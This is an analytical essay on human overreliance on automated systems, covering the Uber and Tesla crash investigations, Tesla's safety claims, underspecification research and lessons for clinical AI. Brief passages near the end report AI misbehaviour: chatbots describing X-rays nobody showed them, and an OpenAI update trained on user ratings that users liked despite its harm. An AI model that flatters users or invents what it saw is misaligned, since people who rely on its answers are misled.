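Waymo's taxis have nobody at the wheel. Most other cars that steer themselves have only driver assistance, which a person must supervise. People are bad at this job, and they tend to get worse at it as the software improves.

### Why a better system can have a worse supervisor

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) described the problem in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Engineers automate a process because a machine controls it better than a person, then ask a person to check the machine and do whatever they could not automate.

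Skills fade without practice, so an experienced operator who has only watched for months may have become a beginner. But operators usually have to take over when something has gone wrong, which is when they need the most skill. They need time to understand what is happening. Operators who ran a plant by hand came in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for its state, whereas someone who takes over suddenly must act on very little information. Bainbridge also cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens.

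A system that makes fewer errors can therefore be more dangerous. In this invented example, drivers pay less attention as the errors become rarer:

| Miles between software errors | Share of errors the driver misses | Miles between missed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 20% | 5,000 |
| 10,000 | 50% | 20,000 |

The software in the second row makes a tenth as many errors as the software in the first, but the driver misses twenty times as large a share of them, so missed errors are twice as frequent. Further improvement in the software eventually outweighs the driver's loss of attention.

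Bainbridge suggested regular practice with manual control, simulator training, and alarms to detect problems. But operators also have to notice when an alarm has failed. She thought the response to failures that unfold within seconds had to be automatic. If it could not be, and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought engineers should not build the system.

Cars differ from the plants she had in mind. Drivers can practise whenever they drive without the system, and a busy road holds attention better than a dial. But a driver often has only a few seconds to react.

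### The 2018 Uber crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with an experimental automated driving system, and an operator sat at the wheel to step in if necessary.

The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. Fortune (2019) reports that it first classified her as a vehicle, then changed the label several times and never predicted that she would cross its path. Uber's engineers had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), they had also left emergency braking to the operator and switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking.

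The operator was looking down towards her phone. She looked up about one second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, and a car at 45 miles per hour covers about 113 metres in that time. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard needs about 60 metres to stop, but at that speed the car would have been only about 20 metres away when the operator looked up. A person might not have seen Herzberg in the dark as early as the sensors did, but the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid her or reduce the force of the impact.

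The board named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its operators ineffectively and doing too little about "automation complacency", the board's term for this kind of overreliance. Other contributing factors were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

Bainbridge's observation that people stop checking a system that has worked well for a long time is the more plausible explanation for the crash. The half-hour limit on attention does not explain it, because the system had been driving for only 19 minutes and the operator had been distracted throughout the trip.

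### 956 crashes and Tesla's Autopilot

Tesla's Autopilot combines cruise control that adjusts to traffic with automatic steering. NHTSA began investigating it in August 2021 after Teslas had crashed at scenes where emergency crews were working, and closed the investigation in April 2024. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 956 crashes before which Autopilot had allegedly been in use:

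| Type of crash | Number |
|---|---|
| Front of the car hit a vehicle, person or object in its path | 211 |
| Car lost its grip, for example on a wet road | 145 |
| Driver seems to have switched off the steering by accident | 111 |
| Car was using a test version of Full Self-Driving | 75 |
| Another vehicle was at fault | 165 |
| Autopilot was not fully on, or had nothing to do with the crash | 81 |
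| Cause unclear, or other | 168 |

The total therefore overstates the number of crashes that reveal a problem with Autopilot. The 211 frontal crashes, which killed 14 people, are the best evidence about whether drivers were paying attention. For 109 of them, investigators could work out how long before the crash an attentive driver could have seen the hazard. The time was at least five seconds in 59 crashes and less than two seconds in only 8. In one crash, a Tesla travelling at highway speed hit a child who was getting off a school bus.

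Investigators also had data on drivers' reactions in 135 crashes. In 82% of these, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

These figures do not show how attentive drivers usually are with Autopilot on, because drivers who noticed a hazard and braked are not in the data. Suppose that drivers are inattentive 10% of the time, and that they fail to react to a hazard 50% of the time when inattentive and 1% of the time when attentive. The share of crashes with an inattentive driver is then

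$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.50}{0.10 \times 0.50 + 0.90 \times 0.01} \approx 85\%,$$

although drivers were attentive 90% of the time. The investigation also had no comparison group of similar people driving without Autopilot, some of whom would have been looking at their phones too. It is good evidence that supervision failed in these crashes, but it does not show how much Autopilot reduced attention.

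NHTSA's comparison with other carmakers suggests that Autopilot's design contributed. The agency called Tesla an "industry outlier" because it combined a capable system with weak checks on the driver. When a driver adjusted the steering by hand, Autopilot resisted and then switched its steering off, which could discourage drivers from staying involved. Other carmakers' systems let the driver steer and then resumed. The agency also thought the name "Autopilot" encouraged drivers to trust the system too much.

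### Do checks on the driver work?

The drivers in these crashes had met Tesla's requirements for staying engaged, but a person can meet such requirements without paying attention. Bainbridge had seen the same weakness in plants that made operators keep a written log to hold their attention, where operators could write down numbers without noticing what they were.

Tesla responded by recalling about two million cars in December 2023. According to Teslarati, a software update made the alerts more prominent, added checks on the driver, and blocked automatic steering for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2025) shows that 98.6% of the cars had received the update by July 2025.

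It is much less clear whether the update worked. When NHTSA closed the investigation, it opened another to examine whether the remedy was adequate, citing 20 crashes of the three main types. We can't tell whether such crashes became more or less frequent without knowing how far the updated cars had driven. The Washington Times (2024) reports that drivers could also opt out of many of the new safeguards.

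A camera aimed at the driver's face can show more directly whether the driver is watching the road, but it helps only if the car or another person acts on the images in time. A camera in Uber's test car filmed the operator looking away, but she looked up only a second before the impact. A camera also cannot show whether drivers understand what they see, or whether they expect the car to brake by itself. To measure the benefit, researchers would have to compare similar drivers with and without camera-based warnings, and the crash investigations do not provide that comparison.

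### Full Self-Driving in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's more capable system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), also drives on city streets. Despite its name, it requires the driver's supervision. Since 2021, Tesla has moved from cameras and radar to cameras alone. At the same time, it introduced software that is supposed to detect when the cameras' view is poor and warn the driver.

NHTSA began investigating FSD in October 2024 and upgraded the case to an engineering analysis on March 18, 2026. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers about 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes, one of which killed a person in November 2023. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the software did not detect common conditions such as glare or dust in the air, or did not warn the driver until just before impact. In some crashes, it also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected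 it.

Tesla began work on an improved version the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's analysis, the new version might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. NHTSA is examining six more incidents and believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have hidden others.

In these crashes, a change in the inputs and overreliance seem to have made each other worse. Glare makes FSD more likely to miss a car ahead. It also dazzles the driver, who may be relying on FSD because it has given no warning. An invented example shows why it is dangerous to treat the two risks as independent:

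| | Share of encounters | FSD misses the car ahead | Driver also fails to react |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear view | 99% | 1 in 10,000 | 10% |
| Glare, no warning | 1% | 5% | 50% |

On average, FSD misses about 0.06% of cars and the driver fails to react 10.4% of the time. Multiplying these averages predicts 62 crashes per million encounters. The real number is

$$10^6\,(0.99 \times 0.0001 \times 0.10 + 0.01 \times 0.05 \times 0.50) \approx 260,$$

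because the driver is least likely to react in the same conditions in which FSD is most likely to fail. If a timely warning reduced the driver's failures in glare to 10%, the number would fall to about 60, even though FSD itself would be no better.

### What Tesla told drivers

In a letter to Tesla dated July 2, 2026, NHTSA wrote that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that they were responsible for stepping in or that conditions had impaired FSD. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA also asked why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024. A driver who is looking elsewhere is more likely to miss a quieter alert, which is why Bainbridge had recommended alarms with sound. However, a quieter alert might annoy drivers less, so that they take it more seriously.

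The letter lists 15 public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, and asks whether each implies that FSD is more capable than it is. In one, Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, a user asked whether texting was now possible while using FSD, and Musk answered, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". Such statements could encourage drivers to rely on FSD too much. But both posts came after the fatal 2023 crash, so they cannot have influenced that driver.

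NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026), dated August 6, gave Tesla until September 23 to answer eight of the 24 questions, including one about how the company keeps drivers ready to step in when visibility is poor. As of that memo, the agency had neither closed the case nor sought a recall. In a separate investigation, NHTSA is examining whether cars using FSD have broken traffic laws (*Information Request ID PE25012-01*, 2025).

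Reports of fatal crashes have continued. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*, describes a Tesla that crossed into oncoming traffic in New Jersey on August 22, 2026, and killed the driver of another car. Police said the Tesla's driver had lost control, while Tesla told NHTSA that driver assistance was engaged. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, report further cases. Carmakers must report a fatal crash if driver assistance was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it, so these reports do not show whether the system or the driver caused the crash. Tesla has also redacted details that might help settle this.

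### Unfamiliar images or missing information?

Poor visibility could cause FSD to fail in two ways. Its training data may contain too few examples of fog, glare and dust. That would be a dataset shift, like the one that made the weather model fail, and the remedy would be more examples. Alternatively, the camera image may no longer show the car ahead. More training would not help in that case, and the system would need another sensor, or software that detects the problem and slows the car or alerts the driver early.

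NHTSA has asked Tesla how many examples of fog, glare and dust it used to train and test its visibility software. The agency has also requested material about an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to the limits of using cameras alone. The document is not public. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) infers from the title that Tesla knew radar would catch hazards that cameras miss, but the title is weak evidence for that.

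Musk defends removing radar by arguing that a poor second sensor can make a system worse. He told Electrek that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but that ordinary radar added more noise than useful information. That could be true on average but wrong in fog, which affects cameras much more than radar. Tesla has said that a new way of processing camera data, "direct photon-counting", eliminates the problem of glare. In March 2026, NHTSA did not yet know when Tesla had installed its updated visibility software or in which cars.

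### Tesla's safety figures

Tesla's executives have called a car using FSD "10x safer" than one driven by a person, and Musk has shown a chart with the claim "85% less crashes". Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal object to the comparisons behind such claims in a letter published by Markey's office (2026), which draws largely on a Reuters investigation. They write that Tesla counted crashes of its own cars in which an airbag inflated, but compared them with crashes nationwide in which a vehicle had to be towed, a broader category. The national figures also include many older cars, as the human figures in Waymo's comparison did.

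These objections could greatly reduce the claimed advantage without removing it. Suppose a company reports 85% fewer crashes, but towing is twice as common as airbag deployment and new cars without the system crash half as often as the average car. The reduction that remains is

$$1 - 0.15 \times 2 \times 2 = 40\%.$$

The real corrections may be larger or smaller.

The senators also criticise Tesla for counting a crash against FSD only if the system was on in the five seconds before it, whereas NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds. In the Autopilot investigation, drivers seemed to have switched off the steering by accident in 55 crashes, 43 of which happened less than five seconds later. A five-second limit could therefore miss up to 12 of the 55, or 22%. A 30-second limit would catch more of them but would also include crashes that had nothing to do with the system.

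Crash data are also incomplete, partly because a severe crash can destroy the equipment that reports it. NHTSA found that Tesla mostly received data from crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, while airbags inflate in only 18% of crashes reported to police.

Even a fair comparison of crash rates would measure FSD and its driver together. A low crash rate could mean that the software rarely makes mistakes or that drivers catch most of them. To show which, Tesla would have to publish how often drivers step in and what would probably have happened if they had not. The combined rate also covers only the roads and weather in which drivers chose to use FSD, so it may be a poor guide to safety in other conditions, such as fog.

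## What the cases share and where the comparison breaks

The evidence for the three failures ranges from controlled experiments to mere suspicion. In this table, "research models" means models that scientists built to make forecasts or publish findings, and "clinical models" means models that alert hospital staff or suggest diagnoses to them.

| | Research models | Clinical models | Chatbots | Image generators | Vehicles |
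|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Shortcuts** | Shown by experiment: swapping the side markers on X-rays changed the predictions | Only suspected: Epic's sepsis alarm may have relied on doctors' orders | Shown by experiment: some models kept their answers when researchers swapped the X-ray | Ill-defined: an imaginary surgeon has no correct face | Only suspected: Waymo's cars may have treated a school bus like an ordinary stop sign |
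| **Dataset shift** | Shown by experiment: a weather model trained without strong storms failed on them | Observed in use: the sepsis alarm's accuracy varied between hospitals | Shown by experiment: GPT-4o named fewer relevant conditions when people described the symptoms themselves | Shown by experiment: using training captions as prompts removed most of the exaggeration | Only suspected: glare and unusual buses may have caused crashes |
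| **Overreliance** | Observed in use: scientists reused faulty data on wars and cancer | Shown by experiment: biased predictions made clinicians less accurate | Shown by experiment: planted errors lowered doctors' scores | Only suspected: generated pictures may strengthen stereotypes | Observed in use: drivers failed to brake for hazards that were visible for at least five seconds |

A failure marked "only suspected" is not necessarily rare. Researchers could retrain a weather model to test for such a failure, but nobody outside Waymo or Tesla can retrain those companies' software. Outsiders have to rely on recall reports and crash data, where different causes can look alike.

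### The case for a common cause

Missy Cummings, an automation expert and former senior safety adviser at NHTSA, argues in *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* (IEEE Spectrum, 2023) that self-driving cars and chatbots fail for the same reason. Both use statistics to guess what comes next, whether a word or a steering movement, without understanding the situation. This makes their failures hard to predict. A car may behave differently on the same road at another time of day, perhaps because the sun is lower, and a chatbot may change its answer when the user reorders the words. She adds that neither can judge whether it knows enough to act, and that both need regular updates because the world changes.

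D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, tested a more specific explanation. Training looks for the model with the lowest average error, but many models may have almost the same error. They form the set

$$F^* = \{\,f \in F : R(f) \le R_{\min} + \varepsilon\,\},$$

where $R(f)$ is a model's average error on new cases from the same source as the training data, $R_{\min}$ is the lowest error of any model in the family $F$, and $\varepsilon$ is a difference too small to matter. Developers end up with one model from this set, and chance helps decide which, because training starts from random numbers. D'Amour and colleagues call the problem *underspecification*: the data and the test do not specify which of these models the developers want.

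To measure it, they trained the same design many times, changing only the random numbers. Then they ran *stress tests*, which use specially chosen inputs to check one kind of behaviour. In the two language tasks, the stress test measured how closely a model's associations between gender and jobs followed the real share of women in each job.

| Task | Versions trained | Ordinary test | Stress test |
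|---|---|---|---|
| Name the object in a photograph | 50 | 75.9% right, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points | 19.7% right on pixelated photographs, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points |
| Rate how similar two sentences are | 100 | Correlation with human ratings of 0.87 to 0.90 | Correlation with the share of women of 0.3 to 0.7 |
| Work out whom a pronoun refers to | 100 | 96.0% to 96.5% right | Correlation with the share of women of 0.26 to 0.51 |

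If the scores on photographs follow a bell curve, the best of the 50 versions would beat the worst by about half a point on the ordinary test and about 11 points on pixelated pictures. In the language tasks, accuracy was only weakly related to how strongly a model associated gender with jobs, so a model could do well without these stereotypes.

Medical models varied too. D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 versions of a model that predicts kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead, using the records of 703,782 patients. When they changed the recorded time of day and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant, accuracy fell by different amounts in different versions. Two versions that differed only in their random numbers changed many of their decisions, mostly for different patients or at different times. Like Epic's sepsis alarm, the model seems to have learned partly from how hospitals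 work rather than from the patient's body.

Ten versions of a model for diabetic eye disease also varied more on a type of camera missing from their training data than on the ordinary test. The evidence for a skin-disease model is weaker. For each of four skin types, the researchers tested whether accuracy varied between versions more than chance would explain, and one test gave a p-value of 0.03. With four tests, chance alone would produce at least one p-value that low about 11% of the time ($1-0.97^4$).

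Underspecification differs from the problem in the early COVID-19 data, where the source of an X-ray was the best predictor of the diagnosis. If a fault in the data were the whole cause, every version of a model should fail in the same way. All five copies of the weather model trained without strong storms likewise failed on Hurricane Lee.

The distinction determines whether fixing a model lowers its test score. When several rules fit the data equally well, developers can require the right one without losing accuracy. D'Amour and colleagues trained a version of the kidney model without the time of day, and it did just as well on the ordinary test. But when a shortcut is the best predictor in the data, developers have to accept a lower test score to remove it.

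These experiments are good evidence that one cause operates in images, health records and language, but weaker evidence about today's chatbots, image generators and self-driving cars. The largest language model in the study had 340 million parameters, far fewer than a current chatbot, and the study included no image generators or driving software.

### Cummings's claims against later evidence

Cummings's most specific claim is that self-driving cars have roughly twice the human rate of rear-end collisions. Waymo's figures contradict this for its own cars, at least for crashes with injuries. In 271 million driverless miles up to June 2026, they had 88 front-to-rear crashes with an injury, compared with 169 expected of human drivers over the same distance. Such crashes made up about half of Waymo's injury crashes but about a sixth of those expected of human drivers, because Waymo had reduced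 most other types much further. Someone who looked only at these shares could wrongly conclude that Waymo's cars were especially prone to rear-end crashes. However, Cummings was writing about several companies three years earlier, and may have included collisions without injuries.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, checked Waymo's record independently. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Per mile, Waymo had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police than human drivers did. It had 76% fewer in Phoenix and 35% fewer in San Francisco, but 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Other companies may do much worse. Fortune (2026) reports that Tesla's robotaxis in Austin crashed about four times as often as human drivers by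 Tesla's own measure, based on fewer than 15 crashes.

Self-driving cars can have a low crash rate and still fail in ways that are hard to predict. Waymo's cars, for example, kept passing stopped school buses while their crash record remained good. Cummings is right that such failures can surprise the developers, but that doesn't mean they are common.

She goes too far when she says that the underlying models "simply cannot cope with a lack of information". Some chatbots did describe X-rays that nobody had shown them, which supports her claim. But Ahmed and colleagues trained ten models to decline most questions that came with blank or wrong images, and Google's symptom chatbot made better diagnoses when it asked for missing details. The Waymo car in Austin also stopped for the school bus and asked for help, but a person gave it the wrong answer.

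Her account of maintenance mixes two kinds of shift. She defines "model drift" as a change in the relationship between inputs and outputs, but her example is a fleet that moves to a city with different buses. That changes the inputs but not the relationship, since a picture of a bus still shows a bus. She also attributes Cruise's collision with an articulated bus to a model that assumed the dimensions of a normal one, but Cruise's chief executive said the car had recognised both sections correctly.

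### Right answers and how to count errors

A weather model's errors are the easiest to detect, because everyone can see within days what the storm did. A sepsis model's errors are harder to detect, because doctors disagree about when sepsis begins. It took three and a half years for other scientists to publish the errors in the cancer-microbe study. Someone who stays home on a chatbot's advice may never learn that the advice was wrong, or may never tell the company. No later event can show that an image generator's portrait of an imaginary surgeon should have been of a woman.

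Self-driving cars fall in between in how easily their failures are noticed. A crash is obvious at once, but a car that passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone may leave no record unless the bus has a camera.

A count of errors also means little without the number of opportunities to make them. In *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, the neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin points out that American companies must report driverless cars' crashes but not the miles they drive. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) could calculate a crash rate for Waymo, which publishes its mileage voluntarily, but not for its competitors.

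The choice of unit can change the result. Most crashes can be counted per mile, but the school bus failures need to be counted per stopped bus that each car met. Fortune (2026) quotes David Zipper of MIT, who wrote that nobody yet knew whether a robotaxi *trip* was more or less likely to end in a crash than an equivalent trip with a human driver. If a robotaxi drives 10% farther to avoid difficult junctions and crashes as often per mile as a human driver, it will crash 10% more often per trip. Epic's newer sepsis model also looked much better when Tuttle and colleagues counted patients than when they counted predictions.

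Researchers must also decide what counts as an error. IIHS judged that only 22% of 736 reported crashes were serious enough for an ordinary driver to report. For San Francisco, IIHS's figure is 35% fewer crashes and Waymo's is 90% fewer. Both may be right, because Waymo counted crashes with injuries over a longer period and adjusted the human crash rate to the parts of the city where its cars drive most.

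Chatbot failures are most naturally counted per conversation. ChatGPT gets 40 million health questions a day. If one in 100,000 of its answers to them were dangerous, it would give 400 dangerous answers a day, but a test of 1,000 conversations would have a 99% chance of finding none.

### Time to step in

A driver may have a second or two to correct a self-driving car's mistake, while a doctor usually has minutes or hours to question a diagnosis. Extra time helps only if people use it to look for independent evidence. The doctors in Pakistan had time to consult reference works, but the planted errors still misled them.

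Daniel Chu, a former head of product at Waymo, described the supervisor's problem to an American workshop on AI in cancer care. *Lessons From the Integration of AI Across Other Industries* (Chu, 2026) argues, as Bainbridge did, that people stop looking when a system almost never fails, and adds that they give up on one that fails constantly. To solve this, Waymo took the supervisor out of the car and relied on remote staff and software that detects anomalies. This prevents boredom at the wheel, but a remote agent can still make a mistake, as the one in Michigan did.

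Supervision also makes it harder to measure how good the system is. Some states judged test cars by how many miles they drove between takeovers by the test driver. Chu objects that a nervous driver takes over more often than one who knows how the car behaves, even when the software is the same. The rate at which doctors override a model has the same flaw.

Chu proposes using the model's uncertainty to decide which cases a person should review. This could help with blurred scans, but it can miss shortcuts, because a model may be confident and wrong, as in the X-ray marker example.

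### Updates, shared software and feedback

A chatbot can change within weeks, whereas many healthcare organizations still used the first version of Epic's sepsis model seven years after its release. Vinay (2025), in *Failure Modes in LLM Systems*, argues that systems built on language models fail in fundamentally different ways from earlier machine learning, partly because an update can break something that used to work. This overstates the difference, since Vinay's 15 failures include unfamiliar inputs and overconfidence, which older models share. But frequent updates do make test results go out of date sooner. D'Amour and colleagues found that retraining the same design on the same data can produce a model that behaves differently, so a stress test result applies only to the version tested.

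Sharing one model changes the pattern of harm even if the average stays the same. Suppose 100 hospitals each build their own model, and each model has a 5% chance of a serious fault. About five hospitals will have a faulty model. If all 100 share a single model with the same 5% chance, the expected number is still five, but either every hospital has the fault or none does. Waymo's fleet and ChatGPT are close to sharing a single model. Epic's alarm was in between, because hundreds of hospitals ran the same model but chose their own thresholds and had different patients.

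The systems also differ in how much their output affects their future training data. A weather agency can safely retrain on recent observations because a forecast does not change the storm, whereas a sepsis alarm changes the records that a hospital may use to retrain it. OpenAI fed users' ratings directly into GPT-4o's training.

### Sensors, maps and rules

Cummings's comparison of cars with chatbots leaves out much of the equipment and mapping that supports a car's learned software. Chu lists Waymo's cameras, radar, lidar (which measures distances with laser light), microphones for sirens, and maps accurate to a few centimetres. Quartz (2026) notes that Waymo's safety record comes only from city roads that the company had mapped in advance. The record therefore cannot show how safe the learned software would be without such support. Tesla's Full Self-Driving, by contrast, relies on cameras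 alone.

Weather forecasters can compare an AI forecast with one from a physics model. There is usually no second instrument to check a chatbot's reading of an X-ray, although a doctor can order a blood test. Such a check helps only if the system uses it. Cummings writes that Cruise's software rejected lidar data that had located the bus correctly.

### Lessons that medicine borrows from cars and aircraft

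In the journal *NEJM Catalyst*, Justin Norden and Nirav Shah use the slow development of self-driving cars to argue that medicine should introduce AI step by step. This Week Health's *What AI in Health Care Can Learn from the Long Road to Autonomous Vehicles* summarises their view that AI should support doctors' decisions before anyone tries to automate them. They think machines may fully replace drivers, but that in medicine it is better for AI to support doctors than to replace them.

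The history of cars only partly supports this advice. Driver assistance was the gradual route, and it led some drivers not to brake. Waymo has the strongest safety record, and its cars have no driver to supervise them. The evidence for using AI to support people is better in medicine, where it helped Swedish radiologists find more cancers in the MASAI trial. But those radiologists had time to study each image, unlike someone supervising a car at 70 miles per hour.

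*Levels of Autonomous Radiology* (2022) adapts the car industry's scale of automation to medical imaging. Such a scale makes clear who is responsible for each task, but not whether the person does it well. For example, a Level 2 car can be dangerous because its driver has stopped watching the road.

Aviation has longer experience with people who supervise machines. *Flight rules for clinical AI* (Ong, Merle and colleagues, 2026), by a group of doctors and flight-safety specialists, proposes that clinicians regularly work without AI and have their unaided performance measured. Students would learn basic skills before using AI, and all clinicians would learn how it fails. Hospitals would also run simulations with wrong AI advice and switch the AI off without warning to check whether staff can manage without it. Clinicians would need enough understanding of what a system is doing to know when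 to stop using it. Pilots already follow a similar rule. If they no longer understand the automation, they reduce it step by step until they do.

Ong and colleagues acknowledge that patients vary more than aircraft and that healthcare has less central oversight. They also identify a problem specific to generative AI, which is that nobody has yet established whether engineers can give a chatbot limits comparable to those of an automatic landing system. Pilots may not use such a system beyond its certified limits, such as a maximum crosswind.

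The proposals are plausible, but Ong and colleagues do not test them. They cite the Polish colonoscopy study as a sign that doctors lose skills, but the Norwegian trial found no significant loss after researchers removed the AI. Switching the AI off without warning could also harm patients. In MASAI, AI-supported reading found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women. At that rate, a programme screening 100,000 women would find about seven fewer cancers at screening if it switched the AI off for 5% of them, although some of those cancers might never have caused harm. Simulations with old scans would avoid this risk, but staff would know that no patient was in danger.

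The psychiatrist Arthur Lazarus, in *AI in medicine vs. aviation* (2026), rejects the comparison with automatic landing. He points out that a runway is fixed and everyone agrees what a good landing is, whereas patients and doctors may disagree about the aim of treatment. He adds that responsibility is clearer when a plane lands itself than when a hospital's AI misses a cancer. These are strong objections to handing decisions over to AI, but weaker ones to the training that Ong and colleagues propose. Lazarus himself recommends the example of a pilot who knows when to question the instruments.

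### Which remedies transfer

**External validation** can be used on any system for which researchers can define a right answer. Cars need tests in new cities, and chatbots need unpublished questions and real users. Image generators first need an agreed standard for what counts as right. D'Amour and colleagues recommend adding stress tests that compare groups of people, change the conditions, or alter one feature of a single input, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the side markers. D'Amour and colleagues also found that a good result on one stress test was often a poor predictor of results on the others, so developers need a separate test for each behaviour they require.

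Such tests cannot cover the rarest harms. If a harm occurs on average once in $N$ miles, the probability of seeing none in $n$ miles is $e^{-n/N}$. Chu gives the American rate of fatal crashes as one per 79.4 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its own rate is lower, a fleet without a single fatal crash would need

$$n = 79.4 \times \ln 20 \approx 238 \text{ million miles}.$$

At two million miles a week, this would take more than two years, during which the software would change many times. Chu's answer is to simulate rare situations. But simulations can be too easy, as the Oxford researchers found when their simulated patients did far better than real people.

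**Staged release** works well for cars because a company can choose where they drive. Waymo started in Phoenix, which has steady weather and a simple grid of roads. Chu suggests that cancer AI also start with common screening, such as breast and lung, and pass rare cases to doctors. This is harder than keeping a car inside a city boundary, because nobody knows whether a scan shows a rare tumour before reading it.

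A chatbot company can release an update to a few users first, but OpenAI's April 2025 update showed that asking those users whether they like the answers is not enough to detect harm.

**Monitoring** a tool depends on learning the outcomes of the cases it assessed. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality advises hospitals to compare a tool's results on their own patients with the manufacturer's figures and to record safety incidents involving AI. Local checks would reveal differences like those between the hospitals that used Epic's alarm. But a hospital with 25 sepsis cases a month could not reliably distinguish a sensitivity of 80% from one of 70%, because chance alone typically moves the monthly figure by about 8 points. Pooling records from ten such hospitals could reduce this to 2.5 points but might hide a failure at one of them, so hospitals need both local and pooled results.

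Recalls work best for shared software, because one company can change every copy, as OpenAI and Waymo did. But a fast update may not fix the problem, as when Waymo's cars passed school buses again after theirs. Recalls work least well for scientific results, because retracting a paper, such as the cancer-microbe paper, does not correct the studies that have already used its data.

Attention checks transfer least well from cars to medicine. A camera can detect whether a driver is looking at the road, but a doctor can look at a wrong diagnosis and still accept it. Hospitals would learn more by occasionally including a known error in a training exercise and seeing who notices. General warnings may make people reject good advice as well as bad, since, as Slotkin notes, people lose confidence in a machine faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. Doctors can also write down their own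 diagnosis before they see the model's. Drivers can't do the equivalent, because the car is already moving when they have to judge what it is doing.
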